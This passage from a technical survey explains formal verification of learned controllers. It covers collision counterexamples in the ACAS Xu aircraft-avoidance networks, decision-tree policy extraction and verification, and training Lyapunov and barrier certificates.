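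The search works backwards from collisions because there are far too many rounded states to follow every encounter forwards. In the water tank example, suppose the tank has just overflowed, so the level is above 60 cm. If the drain was shut for the past minute, the level rose by at most 2 cm, so it was above 58 cm a minute ago. But the controller always opens the drain at that level, so the drain can't have been shut. If the drain was open, the level fell by at least 1 cm, so it was above 61 cm a minute ago and the tank was already overflowing. No safe level leads to an overflow, so one backward step completes the proof.

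For two aircraft the search takes many more steps:

1. Cover the collisions. Only relative positions and headings matter, so the program places the intruder at the origin, flying east. It cuts the circle of radius 500 feet around the intruder into small pieces, and does the same with the headings and speeds. Each piece also fixes the last advisory and whether the aircraft are at the same altitude or closing vertically.
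2. Step back one second. The last advisory fixes the turn rate $c$ of the protected aircraft. Its position $(x, y)$ and velocity $(v_x, v_y)$ then obey
$$\dot{x} = v_x, \quad \dot{y} = v_y, \quad \dot{v}_x = -c\,v_y, \quad \dot{v}_y = c\,v_x.$$
These equations are linear, and so are the intruder's, for which $c = 0$. If $A_c$ is the matrix of the combined system, the state one second before $s$ is exactly $e^{-A_c}s$. A piece with flat faces turns into another piece with flat faces, so the program does not have to enlarge anything.
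3. Run the networks. The program lists every rounded state that overlaps the earlier piece and runs each of the five networks that could have been in charge. It keeps a state only if the network's output is the advisory that the aircraft followed.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter leads to that collision. If one lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where encounters begin, the rounded system has a path to a collision.
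5. Replay the path without rounding. If the original networks also let the aircraft collide, the counterexample is real. If they do not, the program halves one of the grid sizes and searches again.

The search is sound for the rounded system, because any path to a collision would survive every backward step. Bak and Tran also prove that refinement eventually either shows the rounded system to be safe or finds a collision in the original one. Suppose every starting state in a small ball receives the same advisories and ends in a collision. Each one-second step applies an invertible matrix, so the ball arrives as a region with some volume inside the collision set. Once the grid is fine enough, a whole piece fits inside that region, and tracing it back gives a real collision, which is a fault in the original networks. A proof of safety, however, covers only the rounded system.

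### Collisions under ideal conditions

The first attempt used a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Multiplying the numbers of positions, own speeds, intruder speeds, headings, last advisories and vertical cases gives

$$4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200$$

pieces to check. The proof failed almost at once. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a real collision in less than a minute.

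In one encounter, the protected aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The controller orders a right turn at the first reading that puts the aircraft less than 60,760 feet apart and keeps ordering right turns, but 56 seconds later they are 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this, which would probably mean retraining the networks. They also suggest adding a "do not turn" advisory, since "clear of conflict" leaves the aircraft free to manoeuvre.

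The second encounter is worse because there would have been no collision without the controller. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the protected aircraft, flying at 114 feet per second, is already clear of its path. Based on their starting positions and speeds, they would pass more than 4,000 feet apart if both kept flying straight. But when the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the controller orders a right turn and keeps turning the aircraft until it is back in the intruder's path. They come within 254 feet of each other.

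Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the protected aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe. The proof covered 3.7 million pieces and took about 32 minutes. This closed-loop proof holds for all intruder speeds and angles, but only when the protected aircraft flies at roughly 680 to 820 miles per hour. That is faster than an airliner cruises, so few operators of unmanned aircraft would find the range useful.

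The guarantee also does not extend to speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, where refinement found a collision in the original networks at 964 feet per second. This collision is marginal, with the aircraft 498.5 feet apart, 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit. It occurs only when the aircraft are also closing vertically.

Restricting the intruder to low speeds did not rule out collisions either. With the intruder at 390 feet per second and the protected aircraft at 111, the search found a collision after 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft and its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause. A designer can remove the jump by giving the network the intruder's position as $x$ and $y$ coordinates, which change smoothly as the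 intruder passes behind.

### What random simulation missed

Bak and Tran then looked for the same collisions by random simulation, under the same assumptions and with starting states drawn evenly from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches, each with 1.5 million encounters, the number used in the original evaluation of the networks.

Batches averaged 17.07 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but 0.07 when they were closing vertically, because a collision then also requires the right timing. At that rate, about 93% of batches would contain no collisions, so a tester who ran only one batch would most likely find none.

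The simulations also understated the range of speeds at which collisions can occur. In the same-altitude collisions, the intruder flew at 998 feet per second on average and the protected aircraft at 133. The slowest intruder in a simulated collision flew at 928 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390. The fastest protected aircraft in a simulated collision flew at 452 feet per second, but the search found a collision with one flying at 882. Speed limits based on the simulations would therefore still have allowed collisions.

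### Proofs that run forwards

Some closed-loop proofs had already succeeded on easier problems. Julian and Kochenderfer worked forwards from the start of an encounter, using their simplified systems HCAS and VCAS. They divided the state space into cells and used ReluVal to list every advisory the networks could give in each cell. They then assumed that the networks could give any listed advisory at any point in the cell, and computed which cells the aircraft could reach one second later.

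For HCAS, this meant 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion ReluVal queries, which took 227 processor-hours. The set of reachable cells stopped changing 115 seconds after the aircraft lost vertical separation, and it contained no collisions. Because the set is then invariant, the proof holds for all later times. The aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart.

This result is stronger than the rounded proof in one respect, because it covers the networks as they are. But it assumes that the protected aircraft flies at exactly 200 feet per second and the intruder at exactly 185. The proof failed when the speeds were equal, and also when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the turn rates to vary slightly. They then retrained the networks with a lower penalty for alerts. The new networks could tolerate turn-rate variations of 0.2 degrees per second, but they alerted more often. Allowing position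 errors of up to 5% made the computation about a hundred times longer, and the proof failed again. It failed because in many cells the networks might order either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the analysis had to allow for endless reversals. None of these failures shows that a collision is possible, since the method enlarges the reachable set at every step.

The vertical system, VCAS, was more robust. Against an intruder in level flight, it remained provably safe even if the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by 5 feet per second squared, although the guaranteed vertical separation fell to 101 feet, one foot above the limit. The proof failed when the pilot responded three seconds late, because the pilot, still following an old advisory, would pass through the intruder's altitude and then be told to reverse. The failed proof led to a simple rule that blocks a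 second reversal, which restored safety.

Bak and Tran later ran their method at the HCAS speeds on the larger ACAS Xu networks, and it finished in 60.6 seconds. If all 128 processors were busy, that is about two processor-hours, a reduction of roughly a hundredfold. However, their method relies on the rounding step and on assumptions that leave out the delays, sensor errors and turning intruders that the forward method can represent.

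In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues applied forward analysis to the five original networks used when both aircraft are at the same altitude. They chose ten encounters, each with fixed speeds, and let the protected aircraft start anywhere in a strip 10,000 feet by 400 feet. The verifiers nnenum and NNV both proved all ten encounters safe, taking an average of 172 seconds and about 39 hours per encounter, respectively.

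Bak and Tran nevertheless found collisions with the same five networks, though with an advisory every second instead of every two. The two results are compatible because the ten proofs cover only ten small sets of starting states and leave nearly all of the operating range unchecked. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say they did not aim for full coverage. A safety case could therefore accurately report "ten closed-loop properties verified" for a system that can cause a collision.

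Switching between networks has been difficult for general-purpose tools to handle. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) notes that three established tools did not support closed-loop analysis of VCAS, and performs that analysis with a type of set that can represent the switching.

### Whether the table is itself safe

The networks are copies of a table, and even a perfect copy would be unsafe if the table itself were unsafe. Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their results do not distinguish faults in the table from faults introduced by copying it.

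The best evidence comes from the vertical system, ACAS Xa. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with its developers to compare the table with independently proved safe regions. A safe region is the set of encounters in which following a given advisory prevents a collision. Take an order to climb. Let $v$ be the protected aircraft's vertical speed relative to the intruder and $a$ the smallest acceleration that counts as obeying. The laziest permitted response follows the path

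$$h_n(t) = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

until the aircraft reaches the ordered climb rate, and then a straight line. Every other permitted response stays on or above this path. If the intruder is at horizontal distance $r$ and relative height $h$, and the horizontal gap closes at speed $r_v$, the order is safe when

$$\forall t \ge 0:\quad |r - r_v t| > 500 \ \text{ or } \ h < h_n(t) - 100.$$

In other words, at every moment either the aircraft are more than 500 feet apart horizontally or the intruder is more than 100 feet below. Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove that this condition rules out a collision. They also derived an equivalent formula that a computer can check at a single state, without simulating the future.

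Jeannin and colleagues then checked all 648,591,384,375 combinations of grid values in the table. With a three-second pilot delay, 97.7% were either safe or had no advisory that could be proved safe. In the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advisory failed the test although another advisory would have passed. In one example, a climbing aircraft is about to cross safely through the altitude of a descending intruder. The table gives an advisory not to climb, the climbing aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later there is a near mid-air collision. They traced this largely to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing, which the developers began improving.

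Most of these counterexamples are less serious than they sound, because the test assumes that the pilot follows the same advisory forever. The real system can change its advice every second and often delays a disruptive order on purpose. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore introduced safeable regions. An advisory is safeable if, after the pilot has followed it for a short time, at least one stronger or opposite advisory can still prevent a collision. Checking for safeability reduced the counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration, even though the new check covered over three times as many states.

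In the remaining cases, the table's advice may lead to a point of no return. In one, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet above and descending faster. The table advises the pilot to maintain the descent. The strongest descent it can advise later is too slow to escape, but an immediate climb would have worked. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test and not a verification, because the real system interpolates between grid points and they checked only those points. They also studied version 13 of the software. *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, by Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, presents the proved condition used to evaluate version 15, the final version.

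So the table is not a completely safe specification, and a network that reproduced it perfectly would have the same faults. ACAS Xu has a different table, so the percentages do not apply to it, but its designers used the same method of trading collision risk against needless alerts.

Safeable regions are also useful for networks because they turn closed-loop safety into an open-loop property. If every advisory is safeable, another safeable advisory is always available a second later, so the induction continues as it did for the water tank. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) replaced the curved boundaries with straight lines so that Reluplex could check VCAS networks against them. Of 42,032 queries, 3,957 (9.4%) returned a counterexample. That is a share of queries, not of encounters,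 and some of the counterexamples may lie in the margin that the straight lines added. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) also checks VCAS networks against a proved envelope of safe actions. A guarantee obtained this way has no time limit, and the verifier does not have to analyse the aircraft's motion along with the network.

The proofs behind the regions are reusable. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the ACAS X model to show how a safety proof can carry over when an engineer rewrites part of the model. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They treat the encounter as a game between two pilots and prove that, from certain regions, the protected aircraft can always avoid a collision if the intruder's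 manoeuvres stay within limits that the protected aircraft can overcome. The theorem shows that a safe manoeuvre exists, but it doesn't show that ACAS X would choose it.

### Rounding as a design choice

Rounding the inputs may be the most useful part of Bak and Tran's work for someone designing a new controller. A network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, so a program can check the network by running it. The number of layers and the type of unit hardly matter, so designers can choose a larger or more unusual network without needing a verifier that supports it. The method could also work for other kinds of learned controller.

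On the finer grid, the ACAS Xu operating range contains about 23 billion rounded states for each network, compared with 120 million points in the original table. The backward search is practical because it visits only states that could lead to a collision. Like splitting the input box, however, it is impractical for camera images, which have far too many inputs.

The installed controller must also include the rounding step, because the safety proof applies only to the rounded system. On a 250-foot grid, the controller then acts as though the intruder were up to 125 feet from its true position in each direction. Bak and Tran expect the loss of performance to be small, but they measured only safety in their experiments, so a designer would have to measure needless alerts and late turns separately. Christensen and colleagues use HCAS and VCAS to test a different design, which combines a network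 with a table of its errors.

### Absolute safety or lower risk

Developers of collision-avoidance systems can reasonably reply that no system can prevent every collision. If two aircraft are flying head-on and are already too close to avoid each other, every advisory fails. Developers judge a system by how much it reduces risk, comparing the number of near mid-air collisions with and without it over many simulated encounters.

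The collisions that Bak and Tran found are also rare, even when the starting states are spread evenly over the operating range. Real traffic is not spread evenly, and a drone flying at 114 feet per second seldom has an intruder approaching from behind at nearly ten times its speed. In the original simulations, which included sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about one in ten thousand. A counterexample shows that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, and anyone deciding whether to install the system needs to know both.

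But a system can score well on average and still cause collisions. If it prevents a hundred and causes one, its score is very good, even though the people in that one collision would have been safer without it. Bak and Tran criticize the risk measure for this reason, and their tail-chase example supports them. The turn back into the intruder's path is a defect that engineers should fix regardless of the average.

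Jeannin and colleagues' definition of a counterexample provides a workable standard between perfect safety and a good average. They count a state as a counterexample only if the table's advisory is not safeable and another available advisory is. A designer who adopts this standard as the specification does not have to guarantee safety in states where no available advisory is safeable, and a verifier can check it one state at a time.

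## Replacing the network with a decision tree

A decision tree assigns one action to each region of states, as a network with rounded inputs does, but without rounding. It is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, and each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which holds an action. Most trees use only axis-aligned questions, which compare one variable with a fixed number, such as "is the distance below 5,000 feet?" The states that lead to a given leaf then form a box, with limits on each variable, in which the controller always takes the same action.

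A verifier can read the cases directly off a decision tree, because each leaf is one case. A tree with 300 leaves has 300 cases, whereas a network with 300 units has far too many combinations of active and inactive units to list. To check an open-loop property, a program checks the action at each leaf whose box overlaps the property's input range.

### One check per leaf or one per path

A very small closed loop shows how this helps with safety over time. The state is a single number $x$, the next state is $x + u$, and the tree asks one question: if $x$ is above 0 then $u = -1$, otherwise $u = +1$. To prove that the interval $[-1, 1]$ is invariant, we check each leaf:

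- If $0 < x \le 1$, the next state is $x - 1$, which lies between $-1$ and $0$.
- If $-1 \le x \le 0$, the next state is $x + 1$, which lies between $0$ and $1$.

Both results are inside $[-1, 1]$, so a state that starts in this interval never leaves it. The two checks cover every starting state in the interval and all future time. If a disturbance can also move the state by up to 0.1 in either direction at each step, this proof fails, but the same two checks succeed for $[-1.1, 1.1]$.

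If the plant is linear and the invariant set has flat faces, the proof for a larger tree with $k$ leaves still takes one check per leaf, and each check is a few linear programs. Finding the invariant set is the hard part. Without one, a verifier can unroll the closed loop by following every possible sequence of leaves for $T$ steps. There are up to $k^T$ such sequences, or up to $10^{20}$ for a tree with 10 leaves over 20 steps, and the result covers only those $T$ steps.

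No algorithm can remove this difficulty in general. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) studies whether a tree-controlled plant reaches a goal without entering an unsafe state. Even if the next state is just $x + u$, as in the example but with more variables, the question is PSPACE-complete for a fixed number of steps. PSPACE-complete problems are probably even harder than NP-complete ones. With no limit on the number of steps, the question is undecidable, so no program can answer it correctly for every tree. A tree is easy to check against an open-loop property or a known invariant, but not necessarily in closed loop.

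### Copying a network into a tree

Good trees used to be hard to train. On cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a cart moves left and right to keep a hinged pole upright, an older tree-learning method scored only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) proposed a method called VIPER, which trains a neural network first and then copies its behaviour into a tree.

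The obvious way to copy a network is to record what it does and train the tree on the recording. But the tree will make small mistakes, and these lead it into states that the network never visited, for which the recording has no examples. VIPER therefore collects its examples by running the tree itself:

1. Run the current controller (the network in the first round, the latest tree after that) and record the states it visits.
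2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training sample from all the examples, favouring states in which a mistake is expensive.
4. Train a new tree on the sample and go back to step 1. After the last round, keep the best tree.

For step 3, let $Q(s, a)$ be the total reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the network from then on, and let $V(s)$ be the same total when the network chooses the first action too. VIPER draws each state with a probability proportional to

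$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a),$$

which is the reward lost by taking the worst possible action there.

Bastani and colleagues use a problem much like a corridor to show why a tree's disagreements with the network should be weighted by the reward they lose. The best prize is behind a side door near the left end, and a slightly smaller prize is at the right end. The network walks left and goes through the door. A controller that always walks left disagrees with the network only at the door but wins nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but wins nearly as much as the network. Counting disagreements would favour the first controller, whereas weighting them favours the second. In the video game Pong, weighting reduced the tree needed for a perfect score from 7,967 nodes to 769, counting both questions and leaves.

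None of this makes the tree safe. VIPER tries to preserve the network's reward, and any guarantee has to come from a separate proof.

### What the VIPER proofs cover

The Pong tree has 769 nodes and scores the maximum of 21 points, like the network it copies. Bastani and colleagues proved that the tree is robust at five randomly chosen states, meaning that its action stays the same if no input changes by more than a certain distance. To calculate that distance, they used a linear program to find the nearest point in each leaf with a different action, then took the smallest result. The calculation took less than 3 seconds per state, and the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. On a comparable network, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Network verifiers are much faster now, so the gap has probably narrowed. Robustness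 is an open-loop property, so it doesn't cover how the tree's actions affect later states. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the tree never loses at Pong, because they had no model of the game's dynamics.

The proof uses a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent and the ball bounces without friction. The tree for this game has 31 nodes. The field is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so a ball that starts in the upper half should be back there within 40 steps. The proof unrolls only those 40 steps. If the tree always gets the ball back in that time, then by induction it never loses, because the same argument applies each time the ball returns.

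The tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the first attempt at a proof failed. Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical formulas, found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not have this fault. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One adds a question at the top of the tree that forces a safer action in the problem states, and the other makes the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in under 5 seconds that the controller never loses. Lengthening the paddle changes the plant rather than the controller, and engineers of real systems sometimes have that option too.

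For cart-pole, the goal was to prove stability, meaning that the pole returns to rest in the upright position from any nearby state. The first tree kept the pole from falling but was not stable, and neither was the network it copied. The researchers therefore built a new tree that copied a classical controller computed from a model of the plant, with linear formulas in the leaves instead of fixed actions. This tree has one decision node and two leaves. The proof took 3.9 seconds, uses a polynomial approximation of the physics, and covers all states within 0.03 of upright rest in every variable. It depends only on the linear formula in the leaf that contains the upright position.

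Bastani and colleagues also proved, in 1.5 seconds, that another three-node tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the physics. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) used VIPER to extract 21 trees for the standard cart-pole task and tried to verify each one for 200 steps. None passed, and for 20 of them they found actual runs in which the pole tipped too far or the cart left its track. The three trees with near-perfect scores had all passed a ten-step check, which shows that such a check can miss later failures. One of these three failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed the fault.

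### Following a tree through time

Schilling and colleagues also cover the time between decisions, when a four-rotor drone, for example, could leave its safe corridor and return unnoticed. Their algorithm was the first to verify tree controllers in continuous time. It computes a set containing every state the plant can pass through until the next decision, then sends the set of states at the end of that period down the tree. If the whole set falls on one side of a node's threshold, the algorithm follows that branch. If the set straddles the threshold, it cuts the set in two, encloses each part in a box, and follows both branches.

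The drone's tree has 177 nodes, and the proof took less than seven minutes on a laptop. Earlier researchers had verified the network that the tree imitates, but they had to split the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes. The cart-pole tree is much smaller. Schilling and colleagues show a tree that pushes the cart left if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 or its angular velocity is at most −0.201, and otherwise pushes it right. The reachable set for this tree stopped growing, which proves that the tree balances the pole forever from the chosen starting states.

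The number of nodes matters less for such a proof than how often the set of states straddles a threshold, because each split creates another set to follow and adds some error. Trees are harder to verify than networks in this respect because a tree can switch from full left to full right at a threshold and pull the set apart, whereas a network usually gives similar outputs for similar states. Schilling and colleagues could not verify a cart-pole controller that starts with the pole hanging down.

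König and colleagues hit the same limit with larger cart-pole trees, up to seven questions deep. They trained these trees directly by reinforcement learning, without a network to copy. This is difficult because ordinary training improves a model through many tiny adjustments, and a tiny change to a threshold usually changes no action. They used a method called *SYMPOL* to get around this problem. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes how SYMPOL optimises an axis-aligned tree as the policy itself, which avoids the losses from converting another model into a tree afterwards.

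The tool VESPA turns failed proofs into training data. When the verifier finds a box of cart-pole states that leaves the safe region, VESPA traces it back ten steps and starts half of the new training runs from there. This raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but no tree reached 200. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs. The average score also fell, from 496 to 423 out of 500. VESPA did better on a problem with only two state variables, in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, it produced a tree that provably reaches the goal from every starting position. The same loop without the counterexamples succeeded in 46 runs, so most of the benefit on this problem came from retraining and checking again.

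### Starting from a controller that is already proved

A designer can also do the proof first and build the tree afterwards. For a plant with few variables, a program can divide the states into cells and compute every action that keeps the plant safe in each cell. The resulting table is correct by construction but often too large for an embedded computer. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) compresses such tables into trees. It chooses the question that best separates the states by action, splits the table accordingly, and repeats until each leaf has one action that is safe for all its states. Unlike ordinary machine learning, it allows no exceptions, so the table permits every action in the tree and the proof also covers the tree.

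One example is a heating system for a building with ten rooms and heaters in two of them. The table has 52,488 pairs of states and safe actions, and a standard tree that reproduces it exactly has 8,648 questions. But a controller needs only one safe action in each state. When dtControl could choose which actions to keep, it favoured those that are safe in the most states, and the tree shrank to three questions. These use the temperatures of only two rooms, so the building needs two sensors instead of ten. The ACAS Xu table leaves no such choice because each state has a single best action, which may be why trees compressed it so poorly.

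Free choice among safe actions can also produce a useless controller. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) describes a cruise control that must never hit the car in front but should stay close to it. The controller's table takes up 418 megabytes, and an exact tree has 987 nodes. When dtControl could choose freely among the safe actions, it produced a tree of three nodes that only slows the car to its minimum speed. A tree of 11 nodes keeps every safe action, but its questions use formulas derived by hand from the equations of motion. Small trees did help find mistakes. One for the same problem showed the car braking when the car in front was far away, which exposed an error in the model.

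Other tools search for the best tree of a given size. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) treats this as one large optimisation problem, which becomes impractical for large models. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) divides it into smaller problems. Its program, dtPaynt, takes a family of trees and computes the best controller of any kind that is compatible with that family. If this controller is no better than the best tree found so far, dtPaynt discards the whole family. Otherwise, it uses a solver to check whether a tree of the allowed depth can represent the controller, and splits the family if none can.

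In their example, the best controller gets a robot out of a maze in 12.8 steps on average, but representing it requires a tree four questions deep. The best tree two questions deep needs 13.3 steps. On a network protocol with 1.5 million states, dtPaynt reduced a tree from 236 questions to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. But it usually hit its 20-minute limit before it could rule out a better tree. Both tools also need a model of the plant. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) describes a way to find tree policies for black-box systems, which have no such model.

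*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set how much performance may be lost in exchange for a smaller tree. A separate program then computes the tree's true performance to confirm that the loss stays within that limit. In one example, a robot on a slope has to reach a repair site without sliding into obstacles. An exact tree has 33 nodes. Leaving out states in which the choice makes no difference, or which the robot never reaches, reduces it to 21. If the probability of success may fall by 0.001, five nodes are enough.

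That may be a good trade for a warehouse robot, but the five-node tree saves space by allowing a slightly higher risk of hitting an obstacle. An allowance of 0.001 is a million times the hourly aviation target for catastrophic failures. A designer of a safety-critical controller should therefore apply the allowance only to a performance measure, such as travel time, and not to the safety property.

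### The limits of trees and how to work around them

Axis-aligned questions suit many control problems poorly. Suppose a cart with position $x$ and velocity $v$ should push left whenever $x + v > 0$. The boundary is a diagonal line, which an axis-aligned tree can only approximate with a staircase. Halving the step size doubles the number of steps. With $d$ variables the boundary is a surface, and halving the step size multiplies the number of steps by about $2^{d-1}$, which is 32 for six variables. VIPER's tree for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, has 9,757 nodes and still scores slightly less than the network, 4,014 against 4,189. Bastani and colleagues offer no safety proof for this tree.

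One remedy is an oblique split, a question about a weighted sum of several variables. The single question "is $x + v$ above 0?" replaces the whole staircase. Linear inequalities still bound every leaf, so the one-check-per-leaf argument still works. However, there are infinitely many possible weights, so tools rely on rules of thumb to find good ones. The questions are also harder to read, and the leaves are no longer the boxes that the methods of Schilling and König and their colleagues rely on. Researchers are still working on how to train such trees, for example in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026).

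Designers can also use more complex kinds of tree. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a network controller into a tree that behaves identically, so it also reproduces any faults in the network. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* verifies controllers that combine many trees, grouping similar states to make the proof manageable.

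Programmatic policies extend this idea by using a short program as the controller. The stable cart-pole tree is already a simple example, since it tests a condition and then applies a formula. A formula can vary the action smoothly where a plain tree would need many leaves, but the verifier then has to handle every operation the program uses. Early results were modest, and Bastani and colleagues note that one such method did worse than networks even on cart-pole.

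Trees also need meaningful inputs. The brightness of one pixel gives little information about where a ball is, so the Pong tree uses positions and velocities that other software extracts from the screen. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, because a closed-loop proof needs a model of the plant in terms of such variables anyway. Their argument is fair, but the proof then depends on correct extraction, and someone has to choose the variables by hand.

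A decision tree can be easy to read and still have a fault that readers miss. One of the high-scoring cart-pole trees that failed in König and colleagues' tests checks at most three conditions before it acts. Anyone can read it in a minute, but its fault appears only over dozens of steps, as the physics carries the state from leaf to leaf. A reader can notice a strange rule, as with the braking car, but cannot work out by eye where the state will go over that many steps.

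Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic*, expect extracted trees to contain many such faults, and doubt that engineers can repair them by hand without losing performance. They use the tree only to suggest actions within a larger system. A synthesis program treats control as a game against the plant. The controller must satisfy the specification whatever the plant does, and it earns a point each time it takes the action the tree suggests. In their example, a taxi must visit a gas station at fixed intervals, but the tree comes from a network trained only to collect passengers. If the tree's suggestions are poor, the taxi may collect fewer passengers, but it still reaches the gas station on time. However, the program must solve a game over the plant's states, which scales far less well than reinforcement learning.

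## Training a controller together with a stability or safety certificate

A designer can train a controller together with a certificate, a function whose values define an invariant set, instead of searching for such a set after training. The verifier then doesn't have to compute reachable sets.

### Why the inequalities are enough

A Lyapunov function $V$ proves stability. It behaves like a store of energy that the closed loop keeps losing. Let $g(x)$ be the state that follows $x$ in the closed loop, $x^*$ the equilibrium where the plant should settle, and $S$ an invariant set around it. The conditions, in the form that Li and colleagues use, are

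$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne x^*, \qquad V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x),$$

for every $x$ in $S$ and some fixed $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. After $t$ steps, $V$ is at most $(1-\kappa)^t$ times its starting value, so it shrinks towards zero. Since $V$ is zero only at the equilibrium, the state must approach the equilibrium. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which this happens, and $S$ is a certified part of it.

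A barrier function $B$ proves safety. For a plant that moves in continuous time, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, require that

$$B(x) > 0 \ \text{ on } U, \qquad B(x) \le 0 \ \text{ on } X_0, \qquad \dot{B}(x) < 0 \ \text{ wherever } B(x) = 0.$$

Every trajectory starts with $B$ at or below zero. A trajectory could reach the unsafe set only if $B$ rose through zero, but $B$ is falling at every state where it equals zero. The states with $B \le 0$ therefore form an invariant set. For the water tank, the level minus 52 cm serves as $B$, with time advancing in one-minute steps.

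Some tasks need both a stability and a safety certificate, because a stable controller can hit an obstacle on its way to the equilibrium and a safe controller may never reach its goal.

### Learning from counterexamples

The usual way to learn a certificate is a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. Train the controller and certificate on sampled states, with a penalty wherever an inequality fails.
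2. Ask a verifier for any state, sampled or not, that breaks an inequality.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the training data and train again.
4. Stop when the verifier proves that no such state exists.

The guarantee comes entirely from the last check, so the training itself can use any method that works.

In a one-dimensional example of the loop, the plant's next state is $x + u$. The controller sets $u = -3x$ when $x$ is positive and $u = -1.25x$ when $x$ is negative, so a positive $x$ moves to $-2x$ and a negative $x$ moves to $-x/4$. The certificate is a network with two units, $V(x) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

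- With $a = b = 1$, $V$ is the distance from zero. The verifier returns $x = 1$, which moves to $-2$ and raises $V$ from 1 to 2.
- Training on that state gives, say, $a = 5$ and $b = 1$. Now the verifier returns $x = -1$, which moves to 0.25 and raises $V$ from 1 to 1.25.
- Training on both states gives $a = 3$ and $b = 1$. For positive $x$, $V$ falls from $3x$ to $2x$. For negative $x$, it falls from $|x|$ to $0.75|x|$. No counterexample exists, and the third condition holds with $\kappa = 1/4$.

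From $x = 1$ the state goes to −2, 0.5, −1 and 0.25. Its distance from zero rises on some steps, but $V$ falls on every step, from 3 to 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.75.

Training could also have changed the controller. With $u = -1.5x$ for positive $x$, the state would move to $-0.5x$ and the first certificate would have passed. The main reason to train the controller and certificate together is that training can replace a controller that is hard to certify with one that is easy to certify.

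Now suppose the plant model is valid only between −2 and 2. From $x = 1.5$, $V$ falls from 4.5 to 3, as required, but the next state is −3, outside the model's valid range. The proof therefore covers only states from −2 up to but not including 1, where $V$ is below 3. Every state in that range moves to another state in the range. The certified region can thus be smaller than the region where the inequalities hold.

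### Putting the question to a network verifier

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN accept only boxes as input, and a set such as "all states with $V$ below 3" is rarely a box. Li and colleagues get around this by checking a surrounding box $\mathcal{B}$ with an "or" condition. For every $x$ in $\mathcal{B}$, the verifier must show that

$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad \text{or} \quad \big(\,V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \ \text{ and } \ g(x) \in \mathcal{B}\,\big).$$

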